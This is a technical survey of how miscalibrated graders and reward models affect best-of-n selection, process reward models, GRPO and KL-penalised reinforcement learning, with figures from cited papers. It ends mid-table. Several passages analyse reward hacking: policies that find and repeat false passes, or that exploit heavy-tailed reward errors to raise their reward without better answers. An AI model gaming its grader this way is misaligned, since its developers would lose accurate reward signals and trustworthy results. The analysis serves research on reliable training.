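The ceiling applies to each question separately. Suppose a policy gets half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 10%. Our usual grader has a precision of 75% across all the policy's answers. But its ceilings on the two kinds of question are 96% and 25%, so best-of-n succeeds only 61% of the time on average. The pooled precision is higher because most accepted answers come from easy questions.

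The same mixture affects systems that keep sampling until an answer passes:

| First answer to pass | Chance that it is good |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 75% |
| Second attempt | 51% |
| Third attempt | 34% |

Most questions still unresolved by the third attempt are hard, so the base rate of correct answers has fallen. If the penalty for submitting a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the system should give up after two attempts, even if sampling uses no resources.

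Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They used programming problems' original tests as the grader and a more thorough set of tests to judge whether programs were correct. A correct program earned one point, and a wrong program that passed the original tests lost between zero and eight points. With a realistic penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

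They also found that weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. In many cases, GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt was higher than the weaker model's precision, so no amount of resampling could bring the weaker model up to GPT-4o's accuracy. This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that the tests catch a larger share of weak models' mistakes. If a weak model is right 5% of the time and the tests pass 2% of its wrong programs, 72% of its passing programs are correct. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests pass 30% of its wrong programs, 97% of its passing programs are correct.

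### Choosing the highest score

When a grader gives numerical scores, a larger n pushes the winning score towards the top of the grader's range. The ceiling is then the precision of the very highest scores, not the average precision of everything above a threshold. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive it from the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. If s is the slope of the curve where it leaves the origin:

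success rate with many samples = s × π / (s × π + 1 − π)

The slope is the ratio of how often good answers get the highest scores to how often bad answers do. At a base rate of 10%, a slope of 50 gives a ceiling of 85%. A slope of 1 gives 10%, which is no better than choosing at random.

AUROC gives little information about that slope. At a given base rate π, it fully determines only the gain from taking the higher-scored of two samples, which is π(1 − π)(2 × AUROC − 1). With an AUROC of 0.8, the gain is 15 percentage points at a base rate of 50% and 5.4 points at 10%. Dorner and colleagues prove that results with few samples are compatible with almost any result with many. On one school maths question, their graders performed almost identically with up to three samples and then diverged.

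An alternative to best-of-n is to sample answers until one scores above a threshold. For the same average number of samples, this method is at least as accurate as best-of-n if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that a higher score is always stronger evidence that an answer is correct. Both methods have the same upper limit on accuracy.

The highest scores can be less reliable than ordinary verdicts. Iyengar tested picking the answer with the highest combined score from many graders. This succeeded 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it succeeded about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call.

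Montgomery and colleagues point out that best-of-n becomes more vulnerable as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong answer with a very high score. They drew 32 solutions per problem from a reasoning model on AIME 2025, a maths competition:

| Way of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample | 51.9% |
| Highest score | 60.8% |
| Most common final answer | 66.6% |
| Final answer with the highest total score | 68.8% |

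A lone wrong solution with a high score can win best-of-n, but it usually loses a vote against several solutions that agree.

### One threshold for many questions

A wrong base rate shifts every logit by the same constant, so it is harmless in best-of-n, and prior correction can't raise the ceiling.

Voting by total score is an exception. If three solutions share a wrong final answer and score 0.4 each, their total of 1.2 beats a single correct solution that scores 0.9. Correcting the scores for a change in base rate from 50% to 10% lowers them to 0.07 and 0.50, so the correct solution wins by 0.50 to 0.21.

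The offset matters most when a developer applies one threshold to many questions. Suppose a grader weighs the evidence in each answer correctly but always assumes a base rate of 50%.

| True base rate for the question | Chance that an answer scoring 0.9 is good | Score needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.988 |
| 2% | 16% | 0.998 |

A threshold of 0.9 is needlessly strict on easy questions and far too lenient on hard ones.

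Developers often filter training data this way. Suppose our usual pass/fail grader filters 1,000 answers to easy questions, of which 90% are correct, and 1,000 answers to hard questions, of which 10% are correct. It keeps 840 easy answers, 30 of them wrong, and 360 hard answers, 270 of them wrong. A spot check of the whole filtered set would show that 25% of the answers are wrong, but 75% of the answers to hard questions are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues warn that datasets for training reasoning models can contain mislabelled examples for this reason.

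Keeping the top few answers to each question instead would avoid the offset, but would keep wrong answers when all the answers to a question are wrong. A better approach is to estimate each question's base rate, set the threshold accordingly, and drop questions where no answer reaches it.

Some graders' scores already partly reflect difficulty. In Iyengar's bug-fixing data, the average score for a bug correlated at 0.59 with the agent's success rate on it. The grader's AUROC was 0.79 across all patches but 0.75 among patches for the same bug. Part of the overall AUROC therefore came from separating easy bugs from hard ones, which helps with filtering but not with best-of-n.

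Shared thresholds can also decide which questions a model trains on. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) labels a maths question as difficult for a model when a reward model scores the steps of that model's solution below fixed thresholds. If the reward model's scores are too high on hard questions, the method will fail to label some of them as difficult.

### Process reward models overestimate success

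People often read a process reward model's score as the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct final answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this reading on six policies in *Know What You Don't Know*. They had each policy continue each of its partial solutions eight times, then compared the share of correct continuations with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The scores were mostly too high. The table shows results for four of the policies, before and after recalibration.

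| Policy | MATH-500: accuracy of one sample | ECE before / after | AIME: accuracy of one sample | ECE before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 0.28 / 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 / 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 0.24 / 0.15 | 2.7% | 0.28 / 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80% | 0.10 / 0.09 | 8.9% | 0.35 / 0.10 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 76% | 0.11 / 0.09 | 14% | 0.51 / 0.07 |

On MATH-500, expected calibration error (ECE) was largest for the weakest policies. On AIME, which is much harder, ECE was higher for five of the six policies, but the reasoning models had the largest errors. When every score range has equal weight, the weakest policy still has the largest error on AIME.

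One cause is that the process reward model takes the problem and the partial solution as input, but not which policy will continue it. A strong policy might finish a given partial solution correctly 80% of the time and a weak one 20%, yet the partial solution gets the same score in both cases.

Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning each apply one conversion to every score. Histogram binning, for example, replaces each score with the success rate of similar scores. Park and colleagues found that these methods often helped with weak policies, whose scores were consistently too high, but generally failed on AIME. Their own method fine-tunes the process reward model on continuations of solutions to 500 training problems, so the correction can depend on the problem and the step.

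The fine-tuned model predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. For the 10% quantile, the training loss penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the true probability should exceed the prediction about 90% of the time. Avoiding overestimates matters when the score determines how many samples to draw, because an overestimate leads to too few.

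### How many samples to draw

If each sample has a probability p of being correct, the number needed for a probability C that at least one is correct is:

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For C = 99%, the formula gives 7 samples when p is 50% and 44 when p is 10%. If the grader predicts 50% but the true value is 10%, the system draws 7 samples and has only a 52% chance of getting at least one correct answer. Even when p is accurate, the formula only makes it likely that the samples include a correct answer, and the grader may still choose a wrong one.

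Park and colleagues predicted p from the question alone, using the cautious 10% quantile, and allowed at most 64 samples. They still ranked the answers with the original scores, because ranking doesn't require calibrated scores.

| Policy, on MATH-500 | Best of 64 | Adaptive, original scores | Adaptive, recalibrated | Share of the 64 samples used after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
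| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |

The original scores were so inflated that the system drew about one sample per question and gained almost nothing. With recalibrated scores, the system stayed within about two points of best-of-64's accuracy while using 23% to 64% as many samples. It used about four times as many samples on the hardest problems as on the easiest.

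On AIME, the recalibrated system used at least 91% of the samples, so it saved little. Accuracy rose by 7 points for one policy and fell by 9 for another, but most of these differences are probably noise, because there were only 60 problems and the system used nearly all the samples.

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same problem with uncalibrated scores, which fell in too narrow a range to show which questions needed more samples. Its alternative predicts a distribution of success probabilities. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that another method beat quantile regression overall, with both fixed and adaptive numbers of samples.

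### Training on matched steps

Recalibrating a grader can't raise the best-of-n ceiling if the ranking of answers stays the same. Raising it requires a grader that separates good answers from bad ones more clearly. Agrawal and colleagues designed their training method, PRISM, to produce such a grader.

PRISM trains on pairs of steps, one correct and one incorrect, that continue the same partial solution. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the gap between the two scores. The researchers built about 26,000 pairs from PRM800K, whose step labels are mostly positive. They then made harder pairs by treating a later step of the same solution as a wrong next step. In solving a quadratic equation, for example, writing the final root counts as wrong if the simplifications that lead to it are missing.

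This increased the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Training used 132,000 of them, starting with the pairs that the existing model separated most clearly and leaving out those it ranked incorrectly.

PRISM accepts far fewer incorrect steps on PRMBench than the original grader but also fewer correct ones, which raises the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate from 1.4 to 1.9. If a system used the grader's verdicts to choose among many candidate steps, switching to PRISM would raise its maximum accuracy from 58% to 65% when 50% of the candidates are correct, but only from 13% to 17% when 10% are.

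The gain did not extend to ProcessBench, where graders must find the first error in a solution. On the MATH problems there, PRISM caught errors in 72.6% of flawed solutions, up from 67.0%, but accepted 82.0% of correct ones, down from 91.1%. The F1 score, which combines the two rates, fell from 77.2 to 77.0 on these problems and from 66.7 to 64.8 on olympiad problems. The harder pairs may contribute to the false rejections, because they teach the model to reject some statements that are true but come too early.

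Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM improved accuracy by up to 33% in their best-of-n tests on maths and code. The gains were largest for a Llama policy from a different model family than the grader. These tests chose the final answer with the highest total score across solutions, not the single highest-scoring solution. PRISM gives lower scores overall, which can change the chosen answer even if the ranking of solutions stays the same. Better discrimination may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

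## What does reinforcement learning do with a miscalibrated scale?

Reinforcement learning uses the distances between a grader's scores as well as their order, so a distortion that preserves the ranking can change what a policy learns, even though it doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the order. A wrong base rate does no harm when the reward is a logit, but it can do a lot of harm when the reward is a probability or when training compares the reward with a fixed payoff.

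### The KL-penalised objective

Developers who train a policy against a reward model usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is normally a copy of the policy from before training:

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref in the probabilities it gives to answers, and β sets the price of moving. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard solution:

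π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, if one answer scores 0.2 more than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of e², or about 7.

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies all the answers' weights by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. Multiplying every reward by a constant c does change the solution, because it has the same effect as dividing β by c.

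If the reward is the logit of a grader's probability, a wrong base rate adds the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt. This doesn't change the optimal policy, even if the constant differs between prompts. The arbitrary constants in Bradley-Terry scores cancel in the same way.

### When the reward is a probability

If the reward is the probability itself, the constant no longer cancels. For example, a grader trained at a base rate of 50% and used where the base rate is 10% gives odds that are nine times too high.

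| True chances of being good | Scores | True gap | Gap between scores | Factor gained by the better answer at β = 0.1: true chances | The same, using scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.88 | 0.90 and 0.985 | 0.38 | 0.085 | 45 | 2.3 |
| 0.018 and 0.10 | 0.14 and 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 36 |

The grader ranks both pairs correctly, but it makes the difference between two poor answers look four times as large as the difference between a doubtful answer and a fairly reliable one. Training therefore goes mostly toward replacing very bad answers with slightly less bad ones.

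If the odds are k times too high, a small gap near a true probability p is multiplied by k / (1 + (k − 1)p)². With k = 9, gaps near zero become nine times as large, and gaps near one shrink to a ninth of their size. Gaps near p = 25% stay about the same size.

The distortion can make training favour the worse of two approaches to answering. A policy often commits to an approach early in an answer, without controlling how well the rest will go. Suppose one approach always produces answers with a 30% chance of being good. Another produces answers with a 5% chance half the time and a 65% chance the other half, which averages 35%. The miscalibrated grader gives the first approach 0.79 and the second an average of 0.63, so training favours the first even though the second produces good answers more often.

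The developer wants to increase the share of good answers, which equals the average of calibrated probabilities. Using logits as the reward avoids the base-rate error, but the policy is then trained to increase the average logit instead of that share. Raising an answer's probability from 99% to 99.9% adds as much logit reward as raising it from 50% to 91%, so a policy can gain a lot from tiny improvements to answers that were already reliable.

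### What GRPO repairs

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Most versions also include a KL penalty and limit the size of each update.

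Subtracting the mean removes any constant that the rewards share. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that such a constant would not affect the expected gradient anyway. One answer's probability can rise only if the probability of others falls, so an equal bonus for every answer favours none of them. The subtraction only makes the updates less noisy.

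Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences in scale. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that multiplying rewards by a positive constant and adding another constant leaves every advantage the same. In a group of two answers, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, so GRPO treats the two pairs in the table alike.

With more answers, the division can't straighten out a curved scale. Here is a group of three, scored by the same grader:

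| True chance of being good | Score | Advantage from true chances | Advantage from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | −1.24 | −1.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.88 | 0.985 | 1.21 | 0.90 |

With the miscalibrated scores, the middle answer gets more than half as much push as the best one, but it would get almost none with correct probabilities.

The division also cannot restore differences that rounding has erased. Answers with true chances of 88% and 95% would score 0.985 and 0.994, but a grader that reports two decimal places gives both 0.99.

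Compression also reduces the grader's influence when developers add its score to another reward. Suppose correctly formatted answers get a bonus of 0.1. An answer with a 50% chance of being good that scores 0.90 would rise to 1.00 with the bonus, and so beat an answer with an 88% chance that scores 0.985 without it. Standardising the total doesn't change this order. *MO-GRPO* standardises each reward separately before adding them, which stops the reward with the widest spread from dominating.

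As a side effect, the division magnifies any noise in a group's scores when they barely differ. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in a prompt's update grows in inverse proportion to the variance of its rewards. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry model, but made little difference on maths problems with exact pass/fail rewards.

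Dividing by the standard deviation also changes which prompts matter most. Bay and Yearick calculated that, across 215,608 maths problems with known solve rates, those with extreme solve rates supplied 13.9% of the training signal without the division and 24.7% with it. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, omits the division for this reason.

### A fixed payoff exposes the offset

Some developers reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know. A common scheme gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that λ sets a fixed confidence threshold. If an answer is correct with probability p, the average reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p), so the policy should answer when p exceeds λ / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, the threshold is 50%.

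Suppose p comes from the grader whose odds are nine times too high. It scores an answer with a 30% chance of being correct at 0.79, so the reward for answering is 0.59 when it should be −0.40. The policy learns to answer whenever the true chance of being correct exceeds 10%. The error no longer cancels because it raises the reward for answering but not the reward for abstaining. Logit rewards have the same problem if the reward for abstaining is fixed at zero.

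For a pass/fail grader, the policy answers when the chance of acceptance exceeds λ / (1 + λ), which means a true chance above:

(λ / (1 + λ) − FPR) / J

This applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to a threshold instead of a pass rate. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, the threshold falls from 50% to 33% at λ = 1 and rises from 90% to 100% at λ = 9. At λ = 9, the policy gains nothing by answering even when it is certain to be right, because the grader rejects a tenth of good answers.

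Dividing by the standard deviation makes this scheme less reliable. In a group of wrong answers and abstentions, the only rewards are −λ and 0, and after division the gap between them is the same whether λ is 0.1 or 10. With λ = 0.1, a model should answer if it has more than a 9% chance of being right. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that under standard GRPO, agents that answer questions by searching were abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. Subtracting the mean without dividing kept the penalty at its intended size.

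*TIAR* (2026) argues that a fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult. Its reward for abstaining is 1 when every attempt in the group fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all do. This strengthens the incentives to abstain on hard questions and answer easy ones, but the policy still switches from abstaining to answering at a measured success rate of 50%, so a lenient grader would make it answer too often. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) studies models that can give up partway through their reasoning, and finds that a threshold on the estimated chance of success matches the intended reward only if the estimate is calibrated.

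### Pass/fail rewards and Youden's J

Many graders supply a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let q be the acceptance rate, FPR + J × π, where π is the share of good answers. The average reward is q and its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). Good answers earn TPR on average and bad ones earn FPR, so in a large group their average advantages differ by:

advantage gap = J / √(q(1 − q))

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula and uses it to model training. If J is positive, good answers become more common. If J is zero, training has no consistent direction, and if J is negative, bad answers come to dominate.

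The acceptance rate depends on the base rate, so the best threshold for a grader can change during training. For example, a lenient threshold with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 has a J of 0.60, while a strict one with rates of 0.6 and 0.05 has a J of 0.55.

| Share of good answers | Gap with lenient threshold | Gap with strict threshold | Gap with a perfect grader |
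|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 1.1 | 4.6 |

When good answers are rare, most passes under the lenient threshold are false, so a pass is weak evidence of a good answer. The strict threshold has the same problem with failures when good answers are common. The two thresholds are equally good at a base rate of about 44%. Without the division, the gap is J, and the lenient threshold is slightly better at every base rate.

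A grader's gap divided by a perfect grader's gap equals ρ, the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth. In Rad and colleagues' model, ρ is also the grader's training speed relative to a perfect grader's. They say that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. If the two error rates are equal, their equation gives that doubling when half the answers are good, but when only 5% are good, training takes about four times as many steps as with a perfect grader.

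Small groups reduce the benefit of the strict threshold. If a group's verdicts are all the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. At a base rate of 5%, this happens to about 52% of groups of eight under the strict threshold, but to only 4% under the lenient one. Bay and Yearick derive a formula for how much of the large-group update a small group delivers. Applying it reduces the strict gap from 2.1 to 1.3 and the lenient gap from 1.3 to 1.2.

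These figures are calculated on the assumption that the grader's errors are random, so that every bad answer has the same chance of passing. In a controlled study with systematic errors, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that J did not predict how training would go. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude from their survey that random errors mostly slow learning, while false passes that a policy can find and repeat can stop or reverse it.

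### Does noise change the final result?

Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate": as long as J is positive and there is no KL penalty, random errors slow training but don't change where it ends. They show that with a KL penalty, training settles at a mix of good and bad answers.

In the solution to the KL-penalised objective, with random errors and no division by the standard deviation, the final odds of a good answer are the starting odds times exp(J/β). Suppose a policy starts with 10% good answers and β is 0.2. Training with a perfect grader (J = 1) raises this share to 94%, but a grader with a J of 0.6 raises it only to 69%, however long training lasts.

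To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems using GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. They ran tests to check whether each program was correct, then flipped verdicts at random to produce chosen error rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of those problems.

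| J | Good programs accepted | Bad programs accepted | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The results support the prediction that the sign of J determines the direction. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly large for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and scored zero, and that this may have lowered J further.

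Accuracy still differed widely when the experiment ended, so the results can't show that noisy training eventually catches up. The researchers say they remain agnostic about the end point.

At a J of 0.3, the strict grader did better than the lenient one. Rad and colleagues say this supports their analysis of late training, but that analysis predicts the opposite, since errors disappear faster when a grader never rejects a good answer. The advantage gap early in training explains the result better. With 13% good answers and groups of eight, the gap is about 0.75 for the strict grader and 0.60 for the lenient one. The policy improved little from that starting point, so the experiment didn't reach the stage where a lenient grader should do better.

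### Accurate graders can teach slowly

With numerical rewards, the spread of the scores affects how fast the policy learns, even if the ranking is perfect. If the reward model gives all the likely answers nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the −1/3 power of the reward variance among the policy's own answers to a prompt.

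A wrong base rate can cause this problem. In the earlier example, it shrinks the gap between answers with true chances of 50% and 88% by a factor of 4.5. The variance between them falls about twentyfold, which raises the bound on training time by a factor of 2.7.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, treating an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They also compressed the true reward to make a reward model with a perfect ranking but little variance. They normalised all the rewards to a common scale. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

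| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on pairs of the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one of the imperfect models worked better than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. Averaging variance with an overall accuracy measure raised the correlation to 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models.

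Accuracy matters more in longer runs. With imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment, with public reward models, the model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own reward, but not in the true reward. The best reward model also differed between policies, because a reward model whose scores separate one policy's answers may barely separate another's.

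The main experiments used RLOO, which subtracts an average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which should offset much of the slowdown from low variance but also amplify noise.

### Whitening the rewards

Many developers whiten rewards when they train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), subtracting the average reward of a batch of answers and dividing by the standard deviation. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the subtraction has essentially no effect on the policy, but the division effectively multiplies the KL coefficient, β, by the standard deviation. If β is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.2, training behaves as if β were 0.01 on the original reward scale.

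If the policy's answers start to get similar scores as it learns, the standard deviation that divides the rewards shrinks, which weakens the KL penalty relative to the original rewards. The policy can then move further from the reference model late in training, when more of its remaining mistakes may be ones the grader accepts.

Whitening uses the same divisor for every prompt in the batch, so it can't correct a probability scale that is too compressed on easy prompts and too stretched on hard ones.

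### When the KL penalty fails

The KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail completely if those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. A policy can then reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence, without its answers getting any better.

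It does this by giving an answer with a huge reward t slightly more often. To raise the average reward by 10, the policy needs such answers only 10/t of the time. The cost depends on how rare they were to begin with:

| Reward of the extreme answers | KL cost if rewards above t have probability 1/t² | KL cost if they have probability e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 0.08 | about 10 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.00015 | about 10 |

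As the rewards become more extreme, the penalty falls towards zero in the heavy-tailed case but stays the same in the light-tailed case. Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty raises the policy's true quality without limit if the errors and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. Scores for answers written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed, while one reward model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Using the best result 1% of the time would have added about 13 units of KL divergence for a tiny gain in reward. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. They add that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

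A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. This favors probabilities, which can't exceed 1, over logits, which have no limit. A developer who switches to logits to remove a base-rate error loses that protection unless they also cap the reward. A bound doesn't stop ordinary exploitation, though, because a bad answer that scores 0.99 still gets nearly the maximum reward.

### Replacing scores with ranks

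Ranks are bounded and unaffected by a wrong base rate. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces each answer's reward with the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. An answer that scores higher than 80 out of 100 reference answers gets 0.8. Any transformation that keeps the answers in the same order leaves this number unchanged, so offsets, wrong slopes and the curve in a probability scale don't affect it.

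Balashankar and colleagues call this step calibration, but a rank of 0.8 doesn't mean an answer has an 80% chance of being good. If all 100 reference answers to a question are wrong, a wrong answer that scores higher than all of them still gets a rank of 1. Ranks therefore give a policy no signal for when to abstain.

In their experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, a PaLM 2 model trained on ranks won more comparisons against the reference policy than models trained with other methods at the same KL divergence. On summaries, it roughly matched the best of them. A larger reward model judged the comparisons and agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time. The method performed similarly to GRPO, which also compares answers to the same prompt, but needs no extra samples during training because it collects the 100 reference answers in advance.

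A sample of 100 limits the method's precision. The paper's error bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the estimated ranks for a prompt are within 14 percentage points of the true ones. As the policy improves, more of its answers will beat all 100 reference answers and therefore get the same reward. GRPO avoids this ceiling by comparing answers with others from the current policy.

Balashankar and colleagues also adapt the ranks to how people will use the policy. If a system will pick the best of four samples, an occasional excellent answer matters more than a good average, so they use exp(10 × rank) as the reward. This raised the best-of-four win rate by up to 3 points on helpfulness and 8 on summaries over the best competing method. The transformation stretches differences near the top of the scale, whereas a probability reward compresses them when the grader's assumed base rate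 is too high.

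## What have training runs with imperfect graders shown?

In theory, a wrong base rate distorts a probability reward but doesn't change how it ranks the answers. One training experiment comes close to testing this, because it used a single calibrated grader on two sets of problems with very different base rates. In many other experiments, policies were trained on rewards with deliberate errors.

### One grader at two base rates

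Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a grader made by their own company, FuturixAI. The grader is a typed decision model with 26 billion parameters, which outputs probabilities instead of text. It reads a maths problem and a solution, but not the reference answer, and estimates the chance that the final answer is correct. The researchers calibrated it with Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze the calibration. Of those answers, 36% were correct.

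The experiment used the grader to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the probabilities kept their original scale. The main runs used 5,584 problems. Further runs used only the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. Each reward had one run on each set of problems.

| Reward | MATH500 accuracy after training on all problems | After training on hard problems |
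|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary LLM judge, similarly calibrated | 75.5% | – |
| FuturixAI's grader | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 75.3% |
| Answer key plus partial credit from the grader | – | 75.7% |

The grader matched the answer key on the full set, with a 95% interval of about ±1.6 points. It trailed by 1.2 points on the hard problems, which wasn't statistically significant. FuturixAI built its grader from the same language model that the LLM judge used, and the 1.3-point difference between the grader and the judge wasn't significant either.

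Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised another Qwen model's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The random-reward control is therefore important. Here random rewards added only 0.6 points, so most of the improvement came from the grader.

### Does label shift explain the grader's errors?

On the full set, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training. The policy probably got around 60% of this set right, judging by its accuracy on test problems of similar difficulty. On the hard problems, the grader's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. Label shift predicts the direction of both errors, because a grader calibrated on data where 36% of answers are correct should score too low when more answers are correct and too high when fewer are.

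For the hard problems, the prior correction is:

logit(0.17) − logit(0.36) = −1.59 + 0.58 ≈ −1.0

This divides the odds by 2.7, so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.27.

The size of the error also fits. The grader's AUROC on MATH answers like those used for calibration was 0.877. If its scores for good and bad answers follow two bell curves with that much separation, we can calculate what a grader calibrated at 36% would do at a base rate of 17%:

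| On hard problems | Predicted from label shift | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Correct answers scored above 0.5 | 68% | 65% |
| Wrong answers scored above 0.5 | 12% | 9–10% |

The same calculation is less accurate on the full set, where it predicts scores about 14 points too low. The grader was better at separating good answers from bad on that set, with an AUROC of 0.956, so the shift can't have been pure label shift. The two sets also contained different problems, and the hard-problem run used a different reward. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect but doesn't isolate the base rate's contribution.

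The different reward explains an apparent inconsistency in the paper. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that correct answers to hard problems earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41. At 17% correct, those figures imply an overall average of 0.46, not 0.28. They probably describe the reward used in that run, which added partial credit for the share of steps before the first error:

reward = probability + (1 − probability) × 0.5 × progress

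The bell-curve calculation gives average probabilities of 0.63 for correct answers and 0.21 for wrong ones. Average progress on failed attempts was 0.51. Putting these figures into the formula gives about 0.72 and 0.41, close to the reported values.

Agnihotri and Kapoor blame the weaker result on overconfidence and suggest recalibrating with about a hundred labelled hard answers. That would make the probabilities more accurate but might not make the policy learn faster. By the same calculation, prior correction would lower the average score of correct answers from 0.63 to 0.46 and of wrong answers from 0.21 to 0.11, which would shrink the gap that drives learning from 0.42 to 0.35. The grader's limited ability to recognise correct answers to hard problems is a more likely cause of the weaker result than its assumed base rate.

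### Comparison with a scalar reward model

Agnihotri and Kapoor also compared their grader with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. On single answers from the PPE benchmark, the sigmoid of the Skywork score averaged 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct. The 0.90 is misleading because a Bradley-Terry score is not a probability that a single answer is correct.

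They then fitted a calibration for each grader on the same 100 labels:

| Brier score (lower is better) | PPE (single answers) | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
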